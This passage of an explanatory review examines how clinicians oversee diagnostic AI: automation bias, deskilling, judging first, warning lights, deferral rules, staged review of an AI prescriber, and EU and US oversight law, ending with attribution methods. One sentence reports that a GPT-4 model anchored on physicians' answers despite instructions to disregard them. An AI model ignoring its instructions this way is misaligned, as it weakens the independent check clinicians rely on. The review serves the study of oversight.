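A 2025 experiment from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands found a similar change in how radiologists searched, but a much better outcome. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, both with and without AI. With AI, the average AUROC rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, though either change could be due to chance.

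With AI, the radiologists' fixations covered 9.5% of the breast, compared with 11.1% without it, and they spent 5.4 seconds on the region containing the cancer instead of 4.4. This narrower search helps when the AI has marked the right spot, but it could lead radiologists to miss a cancer elsewhere. Jessie Gommers says in RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* that a low AI score probably reassured the radiologists and let them move quickly through normal cases. A low score would reassure them in the same way if the patient had cancer.

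In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane contrasts the study by Taib and colleagues with another from the same month, in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection towards that of breast specialists. Pesapane attributes the difference to the human reader rather than the algorithm. A simpler explanation is that the fall from 71% to 39% covers only cancers that the AI missed, while a detection rate covers all cancers, including the many that the AI marks correctly. The same radiologists could therefore produce both results.

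### Does experience or training protect clinicians?

Experienced clinicians catch more of an AI system's mistakes, but not enough to be a dependable check. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image is. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

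*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. In some of the scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that wasn't there. The last two columns below show how often readers rated those scans as completely unremarkable.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, suggestion right | Mammograms rated correctly, suggestion wrong | Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Brain scans rated unremarkable, false AI finding |
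|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

False findings had no visible effect on the most experienced readers of brain scans, although each figure in that comparison comes from only 30 readings. In the mammography experiment, even very experienced radiologists chose the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

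The radiologists in the mammography experiment had a suggestion for every image, so the gap between the first two columns combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. Their score without suggestions is unknown. A wrong category can mean too much suspicion as well as too little, so not every error is a missed cancer. The AI was also simulated, as Sánchez notes, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI product.

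In a pathology experiment, Aubreville (2026), *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI. The AI improved their performance overall, but in 7% of cases an expert who had been right switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice. Time pressure did not make these switches more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Experts who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so a clinician's confidence is poor evidence that they have checked the AI's answer.

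Training clinicians to use AI is another possible safeguard. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to receive unaltered recommendations and the other half to receive a set with errors inserted into three of the six.

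Physicians with the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. These averages include three cases in which the advice was sound. If the two groups did equally well on those, the physicians with flawed advice were right on only about 62% of the other three, nearly 29 points lower than the other group.

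Physicians could choose whether to use the advice. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the errors may have been larger than the overall effect. The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not fully protect physicians from the AI's errors. It doesn't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken it, or whether partly wrong advice was worse than none, because there was no group without AI.

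### How accurate does the AI have to be?

Automation bias does harm when the AI is wrong, and good advice helps when it is right. Which effect wins depends on how often each occurs. For cancer screening, let *s* be the share of cancers that the AI flags, *a* the share of flagged cancers that readers recall for tests, and *b* the share of unflagged cancers that they recall. Then

sensitivity = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

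Suppose that AI support raises the share of cancers readers detect from 85% to 95% among those the AI flags, and lowers it from 71% to 39% among the rest. The 71% and 39% are measurements from the set that Taib and colleagues filled with errors, while the 85% and 95% are assumptions.

| Share of cancers the AI flags | Readers without AI | Readers with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 84% | 89% | 90% |
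| 0.76 | 82% | 82% | 76% |
| 0.70 | 81% | 78% | 70% |

Readers' chance of spotting a cancer rises by 10 percentage points when the AI flags it and falls by 32 points when the AI misses it. If *s* is the share of cancers the AI flags, the gains and losses balance when 0.10*s* = 0.32(1 − *s*), so the break-even point is about 0.76. A screening programme whose AI flags nine in ten cancers would therefore find more cancers with the AI than without it, even though its readers would become much worse at spotting those the AI misses.

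The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions. If a flag raised the share of cancers that readers caught only from 85% to 90%, the AI would have to flag 86% of cancers to break even. If the share of unflagged cancers that readers caught fell from 71% to 55%, half the measured drop, the AI would have to flag only 62%.

The last column of the table is calculated as if the AI recalled every woman it flags. If an AI flags 900 of 1,000 cancers, its readers recall 855 of those and reject 45, then find 39 of the 100 that it missed. They find 894 in total, six fewer than the AI alone. At these rates, the AI alone finds more cancers whenever *s* is above about 0.89. It would also recall many healthy women whom a reader would have spared, so finding more cancers does not make it the better choice. But at that level of accuracy, readers help by cutting false alarms rather than by catching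 missed cancers.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* measured how correct and incorrect AI feedback affected people's accuracy, rather than their sensitivity, in reading X-rays. Participants interpreted the X-rays, saw the AI's decision and a heat map, and could then change their answer. Accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. If those effects didn't depend on the AI's error rate, the feedback would improve overall accuracy as long as the AI was right about more than 26% of the images. Students gained 13.0 points and lost 9.6, so their break-even point would be 42%. Everyone answered before seeing the AI's decision, which may be why the losses were so much smaller than in the mammography studies.

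### Rejecting correct advice

Clinicians also underweight or reject the AI system's sound advice, as the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues and the clinical officers in Kenya often did.

The same clinicians can both accept wrong suggestions from an AI system and reject correct ones. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists accepted many of the supposed AI's wrong suggestions. When it suggested the correct category, they still gave a different one about a fifth of the time. We would expect this if they often couldn't tell correct suggestions from wrong ones.

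Clinicians may also dislike the software. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway who used a program that highlights growths during colonoscopy. Among the less experienced doctors, the share of procedures in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the program. Among the experienced doctors, it went from 28.3% to 26.7%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors may have been less enthusiastic about the program and used it less effectively. Some doctors found its sound signal disturbing, and false marks could be tiring.

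Other explanations are possible. Doctors judged polyp size by eye, and the less experienced ones may have overestimated it, which would inflate their figures. Less experienced doctors may also have had more to gain from being shown where to look.

Reducing one of these two failures can increase the other. Suppose a hospital warns its readers about automation bias and they become more sceptical, so that they recall 55% of unflagged cancers instead of 39%, but only 90% of flagged ones instead of 95%. With an AI that flags 70% of cancers, overall sensitivity rises from 78.2% to 79.5%. With one that flags 90%, it falls from 89.4% to 86.5%. Because general scepticism can do harm when the AI is strong, patients need readers who become more sceptical only where the AI is likely to be wrong.

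### Do clinicians lose the skill to check?

So far, the errors have come from clinicians who had the ability to do better. Years of AI help could weaken that ability, until clinicians cannot spot the AI's mistakes even when they try.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) brought wide attention to the worry that doctors lose skill after working with AI. Four Polish centres introduced polyp-detection software at the end of 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of procedures in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of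 648). The drop remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

If the drop is real, it also weakens the case for the software. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of procedures before the software arrived. Afterwards, they found them in 25.3% of procedures on days with the AI on and 22.4% on days without it. The apparent gain of about three points with the AI on still left detection below its original rate. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI in the same way, because doctors in the comparison group were also using it on other patients.

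Even with AI, the detection rate was lower than it had been earlier without it. If the AI helps at all, this suggests that something else had changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres filled the free places from their waiting lists, and procedures rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, argues that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months.

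Details in the paper support some caution. Rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest, as would be expected if those high rates were partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas found per procedure did not change. Budzyń and colleagues raise many of these problems, and in a later reply to letters they described the study as designed to generate hypotheses.

Two other studies found no loss of skill. The experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 28.3% of procedures before they started using their AI program and 27.2% after they stopped. Pedersen and colleagues point out that they measured performance after the AI was removed, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The Polish effect could therefore be a habit that fades once the AI is removed. But the confidence interval for the Norwegian result allows for a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly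 as large as the Polish fall.

Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a Japanese centre that put AI in half its examination rooms. In 4,712 matched patients over three years, adenoma detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. Henry and East, in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), point out that doctors in the study found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it. They suspect that the software draws attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answers that the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, so doctors would hardly need AI to see them, and that unmeasured differences between the patients are a likelier cause. That is plausible, though a distracted doctor can also miss large growths.

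Trainees are a separate case because they haven't yet developed the skills that experienced clinicians might lose. The little evidence so far is encouraging but inconclusive. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared only six doctors and found that those who had learned colonoscopy with AI later scored better on quality measures than those trained without it.

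Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) would not call a drop in unaided performance a loss. In a letter about the Polish study, they argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians sensibly turn their attention elsewhere, for example to exposing more of the bowel wall. They think this becomes unsafe when hospitals fail to preserve the skills that people need if the tool is absent or misleading.

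Oversight depends most on clinicians' skill at finding lesions the software misses. Detection software finds adenomas well. Sessile serrated lesions look quite different, take more effort to spot and can also lead to cancer, but the Polish study left them out of its detection rate. In their reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and colleagues agree that any loss of skill could be greater for these lesions, but nobody has yet tested this in a clinical trial.

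## Which ways of organising oversight work best?

Experience and training protect clinicians only partly against an AI system's mistakes, so researchers have also tried changing how the work is organised. A clinician can judge the case before seeing the AI's answer. Software can flag the AI's suggestions that are most likely to be wrong. The AI can decide some cases alone and pass the rest to a clinician, or it can decide every case and clinicians can audit a sample afterwards.

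### Who should go first?

A clinician who sees the AI's answer first may anchor on it, and the obvious remedy is to have the clinician commit to an answer beforehand. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (npj Digital Medicine, 2026), gives the full results of the collaborative GPT-4 trial described earlier, which compared the two orders. Seventy US physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. One group saw the model's diagnoses before giving their own. The other group wrote down their answers, pasted them into the system with the case, and could revise them after reading the model's reply.

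Physicians averaged 85% when they saw the model's answer first and 82% when they answered first. Those who answered first had averaged 75% before seeing the model's answer. The three-point gap could be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the model's answer first did 8.9 points better (1.1 to 16). The model alone averaged 87%, with a median of 89.5%, so there was no sign that physicians improved on it in either order.

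Part of the problem was that the model anchored on the physicians' diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, and 3% of the time when the model did. This happened even though the model had instructions to disregard the physician's answer. Because a second opinion is a poor check if it repeats the first, a hospital could give the model the case without the physician's answer.

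Everett and colleagues did not plant errors in the model's advice, so their trial can't show whether going first protects a physician from bad advice. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with an AI that got steadily worse. Thirty physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. They had read that the AI was 96% accurate, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half the participants had to classify each recording before seeing the AI's answer.

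Accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. On those last ten, participants who had judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the others. Their initial answers were no less accurate than before, so they had often reached the right answer and then abandoned it. Only six of the 48 participants said afterwards, without being asked, that the AI had become less reliable. Their confidence in their own judgement had dropped faster than their trust in the AI.

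No real product is likely to fail this completely, and the researchers also mismatched the sound and the picture in the last ten recordings, which makes that result harder to interpret. But the experiment doesn't support the idea that judging first is enough. It also casts doubt on one explanation for the small losses in the X-ray experiment described earlier, which is that everyone answered before seeing the AI's decision.

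Having clinicians judge a case before they see the AI's output is still useful, because it records what they thought unaided. Developers need these records to get labels that the model hasn't influenced, and hospitals need them to work out which cases the AI could safely decide alone.

### Warnings on doubtful suggestions

A general warning about automation bias can make clinicians reject good advice along with bad. A warning attached to particular suggestions might avoid this. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, beside each recommendation,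 a numerical rating and a traffic light.

Three language models supplied the ratings. In the trial design that Lahore University of Management Sciences registered, each model rates its confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests, orange if it is between that and 100%, and green only at 100%. If ChatGPT's accuracy were 80%, for example, ratings of 90%, 70% and 60% would average 73% and turn the light red.

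Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning (1.4 to 13.9), averaged over all six cases. If the warnings made no difference when the advice was sound, the gain on the three cases with flawed advice would be about 15 points. The trial tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which helped.

How well this would work in a hospital depends on whether the rating models can spot the errors that a language model makes on its own, which may be harder to spot than errors that researchers insert. One of the three raters was GPT-5.1, and a model may well approve its own mistakes. A green light on a wrong answer could do harm because it gives the physician a reason not to check.

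Suppose physicians catch 45% of wrong recommendations without lights, 70% of those with a red light and 30% of those with a green one. If the lights turn red for 80 of 100 wrong recommendations, physicians catch 62. If they turn red for only 30, physicians catch 42, fewer than the 45 they would catch without lights. The lights help only if they turn red for more than about 38.

### Letting the AI pass cases to a clinician

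Another approach is to show the clinician only some of the cases. In deferral, the software decides a case itself or passes it on, depending on which of the two is more likely to be right. The basic rule is to defer when

P(clinician is right | this case) ≥ P(the model's top category is right | this case)

If the model assigns an X-ray a well-calibrated 0.70 probability of pneumonia and clinicians are right on 80% of similar X-rays, the X-ray goes to a clinician. If the model's probability is 0.95, the software makes the diagnosis.

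Estimating how often clinicians are right takes past cases that have both a clinician's unaided answer and a reference standard. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, describe the usual way to fit the rule. Developers add an extra category, "defer", to the classifier, which then divides a total of 1 among all its categories. Writing *q* for each category's share, the loss on one training film is

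*L* = −ln *q*(label) − *c* ln *q*(defer)

where *c* is 1 if the clinician was right about that film and 0 otherwise. Suppose the shares are 0.5 for pneumonia, 0.2 for no pneumonia and 0.3 for "defer", and the label is pneumonia. If the clinician was wrong, the loss is 0.69 and training lowers the "defer" score. If the clinician was right, the loss is 1.90 and training raises it. Over many similar films, the share for "defer" settles in proportion to how often clinicians are right, and each other share in proportion to how often that category is correct. Choosing the largest share therefore applies the rule.

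A hospital usually can't retrain a commercial product this way. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, designed a system called CoDoC that needs only the product's confidence score. For each past case it takes that score, the clinician's verdict and the true answer, such as a biopsy result. It then estimates how well the AI and the clinician each do at every level of the score, smoothing across neighbouring scores because the data may include few cancers. It defers wherever the clinician would do more to raise

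λ × sensitivity + (1 − λ) × specificity

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much sensitivity counts. As an invented example, take 10,000 women, 200 of them with cancer. The AI gives 200 of the 10,000 a middling score just above its threshold, so it would recall them all.

| Women with middling scores | Number | AI right | Radiologist right | Effect of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 20 | 20 | 15 | Sensitivity falls 2.5 points |
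| No cancer | 180 | 0 | 160 | Specificity rises 1.6 points |

The radiologist is right about 175 of these women and the AI about only 20. But with equal weights (λ = 0.5), the system would not defer to the radiologist, because five missed cancers are a larger share of all cancers than 160 false alarms are of all healthy women. It would defer only if λ were below about 0.4. Whoever chooses λ has to judge how bad a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm.

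Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 British women. The normal process, with two readers and no AI, produced 39 false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. When CoDoC passed doubtful cases to that process, false alarms fell to 31 per 1,000. Sensitivity was about the same (68.3% against 67.6%), and readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7.

Dvijotham and colleagues also tested their rule with five commercial products that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using records from Bangladesh. It improved specificity for three of them but gave no benefit over the AI alone for the two most accurate. To check whether a better rule would have helped those two, they fitted a much more flexible version directly to the test data, including the correct answers, and it still gave almost no improvement. When an AI is much better than the available readers, its confidence score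 may not identify any group of cases that the readers would handle better.

### Later tests of deferral

CoDoC's results are several years old and come from replaying decisions clinicians had already made. Radiologists who receive only the doubtful images may read them differently. A Dutch study described in RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) has the same limitation. Its AI estimated the probability of cancer in each mammogram, measured its uncertainty separately, and decided alone only when it was certain. It decided 38% of examinations alone, with cancer detection and recall rates almost the same as with two radiologists. About one in five recalled women would have been recalled without a radiologist seeing their images.

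*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays with and without AI. Choosing between the AI and an unaided radiologist gave an accuracy of 92.0%, no better than the AI alone. Adding a third option, a radiologist who can see the AI's output, raised accuracy to 97.5%. This is slightly at odds with Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that most cases should go to either the AI or a radiologist, not both.

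The best version decided where to send each film using only the finding in question, such as fluid around the lungs, and the AI's output, without analysing the film itself. A version that used only the finding did equally well. The system seems mostly to have learned which reader was best for each finding, which a hospital could write down as a short list. Sun and colleagues also pooled several radiologists into one average reader, so the gain might differ for an individual radiologist on duty.

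The best evidence that an AI can decide some cases alone comes from a trial in live screening. In *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) enrolled 31,301 women and applied two strategies to each woman's images. One was standard reading by two radiologists, and in the other no radiologist read the examinations the AI classed as low risk. In MASAI, by contrast, at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

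According to a summary from the Institut national du cancer (2026), the French cancer agency, radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, but recalls also rose by 14.8%, too much to meet the trial's non-inferiority standard. The extra recalls must have come from the examinations that radiologists read, since nobody is recalled from an examination that the AI has cleared. The trial therefore supports leaving low-risk mammograms unread more strongly than it supports the way radiologists handled the rest. However, detection at screening doesn't count cancers that both strategies missed, so interval cancers would be a better test.

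A deferral rule can also go out of date. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 12 NHS sites ran Google's mammography AI on live cases without letting it affect care. The data differed enough from the earlier test data that the threshold needed recalibrating. Clinicians' performance can also change during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Their own system tracks whether a clinician's recent answers were right and sends fewer cases to one who is tired. It beat standard deferral, but only with simulated clinicians.

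### Should clinicians and AI have separate roles?

Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, argue for dividing the work more sharply. "We're stuck between distrust and dependence," Rajpurkar says in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*. A radiologist who sees an AI's opinion has to decide how far to trust it, and the experiments described earlier suggest that radiologists do this badly. Rajpurkar and Topol propose three arrangements that mostly avoid the problem:

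- The AI prepares the patient's history from the health record, and the radiologist then interprets the images.
- The radiologist interprets the images first, and the AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- The AI handles some cases, radiologists handle others, and they share the remainder.

In the first two, the AI doesn't offer a competing diagnosis for the radiologist to anchor on, although a history that leaves out something important could also mislead them. The third is a form of deferral and has been tested the most. Rajpurkar and Topol want pilot programmes to test all of them in clinics.

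Ong, Merle and colleagues, in *Flight rules for clinical AI*, prefer a partnership in which the clinician stays in command and the AI acts as a "digital copilot". Their main reason is that clinicians contribute knowledge of the patient's situation. For example, a model given only the film may flag a shadow as suspicious, while the radiologist knows that the patient had surgery there last month. A deferral rule can't be relied on to catch such cases because it uses only the information the software has. If the AI is confident about the shadow, the film never reaches anyone who knows about the operation.

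How much context beyond the images matters depends on the task. Women who attend breast screening usually have no symptoms, and most of the evidence is in the images, whereas in an emergency department much of it is elsewhere. In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the clinical history improved radiologists' estimates by only 4% on average, but a small average improvement can include a few patients for whom the history made a large difference. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) acknowledges that AI alone can beat clinicians using the same AI on complex reasoning tasks, but argues that such tasks do not reflect the breadth of clinical practice. The argument that clinicians have context the AI lacks will get weaker as models gain access to the full record, though a record still leaves out what a doctor notices in the room.

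Ong and colleagues also want clinicians to do a minimum amount of work without AI, sometimes during unannounced breaks from it, and hospitals to monitor how often clinicians agree with the software. Both measures would help show whether clinicians are still checking the software's output.

### Loosening review in stages

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. As Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions after they are made. Beyond that, a physician checks only a weekly sample. The AI can prescribe only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits the harm a mistake could do.

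Finding no serious errors at a given stage only limits how high the true error rate is likely to be. If that rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no serious errors in *n* patients is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 100 patients, that chance is still 5% when *p* is about 3%. So a physician who finds no serious errors in the first 100 patients can be reasonably sure only that the rate is below about 3%. After 500 patients without one, the limit is about 0.6%, or up to 60 serious errors in every 10,000 patients.

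These limits assume that physicians recognise every serious error. If they catch only half, the true error rate could be about 6% even when they find none in 100 patients.

A weekly sample is good for detecting large changes but slow to detect small ones. If the physician checked 20 prescriptions a week and 1% contained a serious error, each week's sample would have only an 18% chance of including one, and the first would take more than five weeks to appear on average. By then many other patients would have received a wrong prescription. Individual clinicians can also miss a steep decline. When asked directly whether the AI had changed, 30 of Schlicker and colleagues' 48 participants did not report that it had become less reliable. Someone who compares results across hundreds of patients has a better chance of noticing. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers share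 this job, because they can monitor results on a larger scale.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act legally requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high risk, which include many diagnostic products. *Beyond Automation*, a paper on medical responsibility, explains that Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret their output, and override or stop them. The required measures depend on the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For a hospital, this means naming qualified staff for each high-risk system, according to the compliance guide *The EU AI Act*.

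These duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for other high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

Under US law, some software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device if the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA explains how it applies this test in its guidance on clinical decision support software, revised in January 2026. Software that analyses medical images can't use the exemption, so the FDA regulates an image classifier as a device however carefully radiologists check its results.

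Neither Article 14 nor the US exemption sets a minimum share of the AI's errors that the reviewer must catch. A hospital could comply with Article 26 by appointing a trained radiologist with authority to overrule the AI, even if that radiologist missed most of its errors.

### Who carries the responsibility?

In a BMJ article, *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon (2026) argues that this kind of review shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. In the article's example, an endocrinologist sees what looks like a harmless cyst in a patient's thyroid, and an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to a needless biopsy. The endocrinologist is officially free to overrule the tool, but doing so means extra paperwork and, if the AI turns out to be right, possible legal liability for a delayed cancer diagnosis.

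Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that sets out four conditions for oversight to protect patients. Clinicians need knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. The endocrinologist's authority is weak because using it is burdensome. The participants in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment met three of the four conditions, which was not enough. They had the authority and ability to overrule the AI with a single answer, and the time to replay each recording as often as they liked. They lacked knowledge of the system, since the only accuracy figure they had was 96% and nobody told them when it stopped being true.

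The legal scholar Nicholson Price makes a related proposal, described in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). He says that while clinicians remain in the loop, hospitals should give them clear and limited tasks, with training and continuing support. For example, a hospital could ask a radiologist to confirm that a marked spot is a real lesion, rather than to guarantee that the software is safe.

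Clinician oversight requires enough clinicians to do it. Pakenham-Walsh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, quotes a Lancet viewpoint by Abulibdeh and colleagues, who call continuous human oversight "structurally unrealistic and possibly risk-enhancing" in many poorer countries, where each clinician has a very large number of patients. Requiring a doctor to approve every result may delay treatment, or may lead doctors to approve results without reading them.

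For the long term, Price proposes evaluating AI systems as independent tools that can work where medical expertise is scarce. The tuberculosis results from Bangladesh somewhat support this, since radiologists added nothing to the two best products. Abulibdeh and colleagues are more wary, because an AI can spread existing inequities on a much larger scale than any single doctor could. They want local communities to be able to suspend a harmful system, and the organisations that build and deploy it to be liable. These proposals could work together, but a clinic with no radiologist would first need evidence of how the AI performs alone on its own patients.

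## How do saliency and attribution methods work, and how are they tested?

Developers often help clinicians interpret a model's output by adding a method that gives each input an attribution, a score for how much it contributed to that output. Software can draw these scores over an image as a heat map, called a saliency map, which a radiologist sees beside the model's flag. For a model that uses vital signs, the scores usually appear as a ranked list of measurements.

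Different methods often give different attributions for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Much of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things.

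### Gradients

The simplest method uses the gradient, which is the slope of the model's score with respect to each input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, scored each pixel by the size of this slope:

attribution of pixel *i* = |∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ|

Here *S* is the model's score for a category, before conversion to a probability, and *x*ᵢ is the brightness of pixel *i*. The result shows which pixels would move the score most if they changed slightly. In the simple pneumonia classifier described earlier, the score is a weighted sum, so the slope for haziness is its weight, 0.50. A deep network behaves roughly like a weighted sum for images very close to the one in question, with the gradient supplying the weights.

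This method can fail when a score levels off. Suppose a risk score rises with a blood measurement *x* until it reaches 1 and then stays there, so that *f*(*x*) = min(1, *x*). A patient with a measurement of 2 has a score of 1. Changing the measurement slightly leaves the score at 1, so the gradient is 0 and the measurement seems irrelevant, even though a measurement of 0 would have given a score of 0.

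### Integrated Gradients and the choice of baseline

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used this function to argue for a different method, Integrated Gradients. It starts from a baseline *x*′, an input chosen to represent the absence of information, and averages the slope along the straight line from there to the real input:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

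The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. For the blood measurement, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, the whole change in the output. The attributions always add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the baseline, a property called completeness. A different baseline changes the answer:

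| Baseline | Distance to *x* = 2 | Average slope | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three attributions are correct. This patient's measurement explains the entire score if the baseline is a patient whose measurement is 0, and none of it if the baseline is a patient whose measurement is 1, because that patient gets the same score. A doctor who sees the attribution without the baseline can't tell which comparison it describes.

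For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline. But air appears black on a chest X-ray, and a pixel that matches the baseline always gets an attribution of zero, because *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ is zero. A classifier could therefore detect a collapsed lung from the black band of air around it, yet the blackest part of that band would be blank on the map. Sarpong and Commey cite work showing that switching from a zero baseline to an average one can reverse the sign of most attributions for the same model and input.

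### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Imagine revealing a patient's measurements to the model one at a time, in random order. The Shapley value of a measurement is the average change in the output when its turn comes:

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)!/*d*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

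The sum covers every set *S* of inputs other than *i*, and *d* is the total number of inputs. *v*(*S*) is the output when the model is given only the inputs in *S*. The fraction is the probability that exactly those inputs come before input *i* in a random order.

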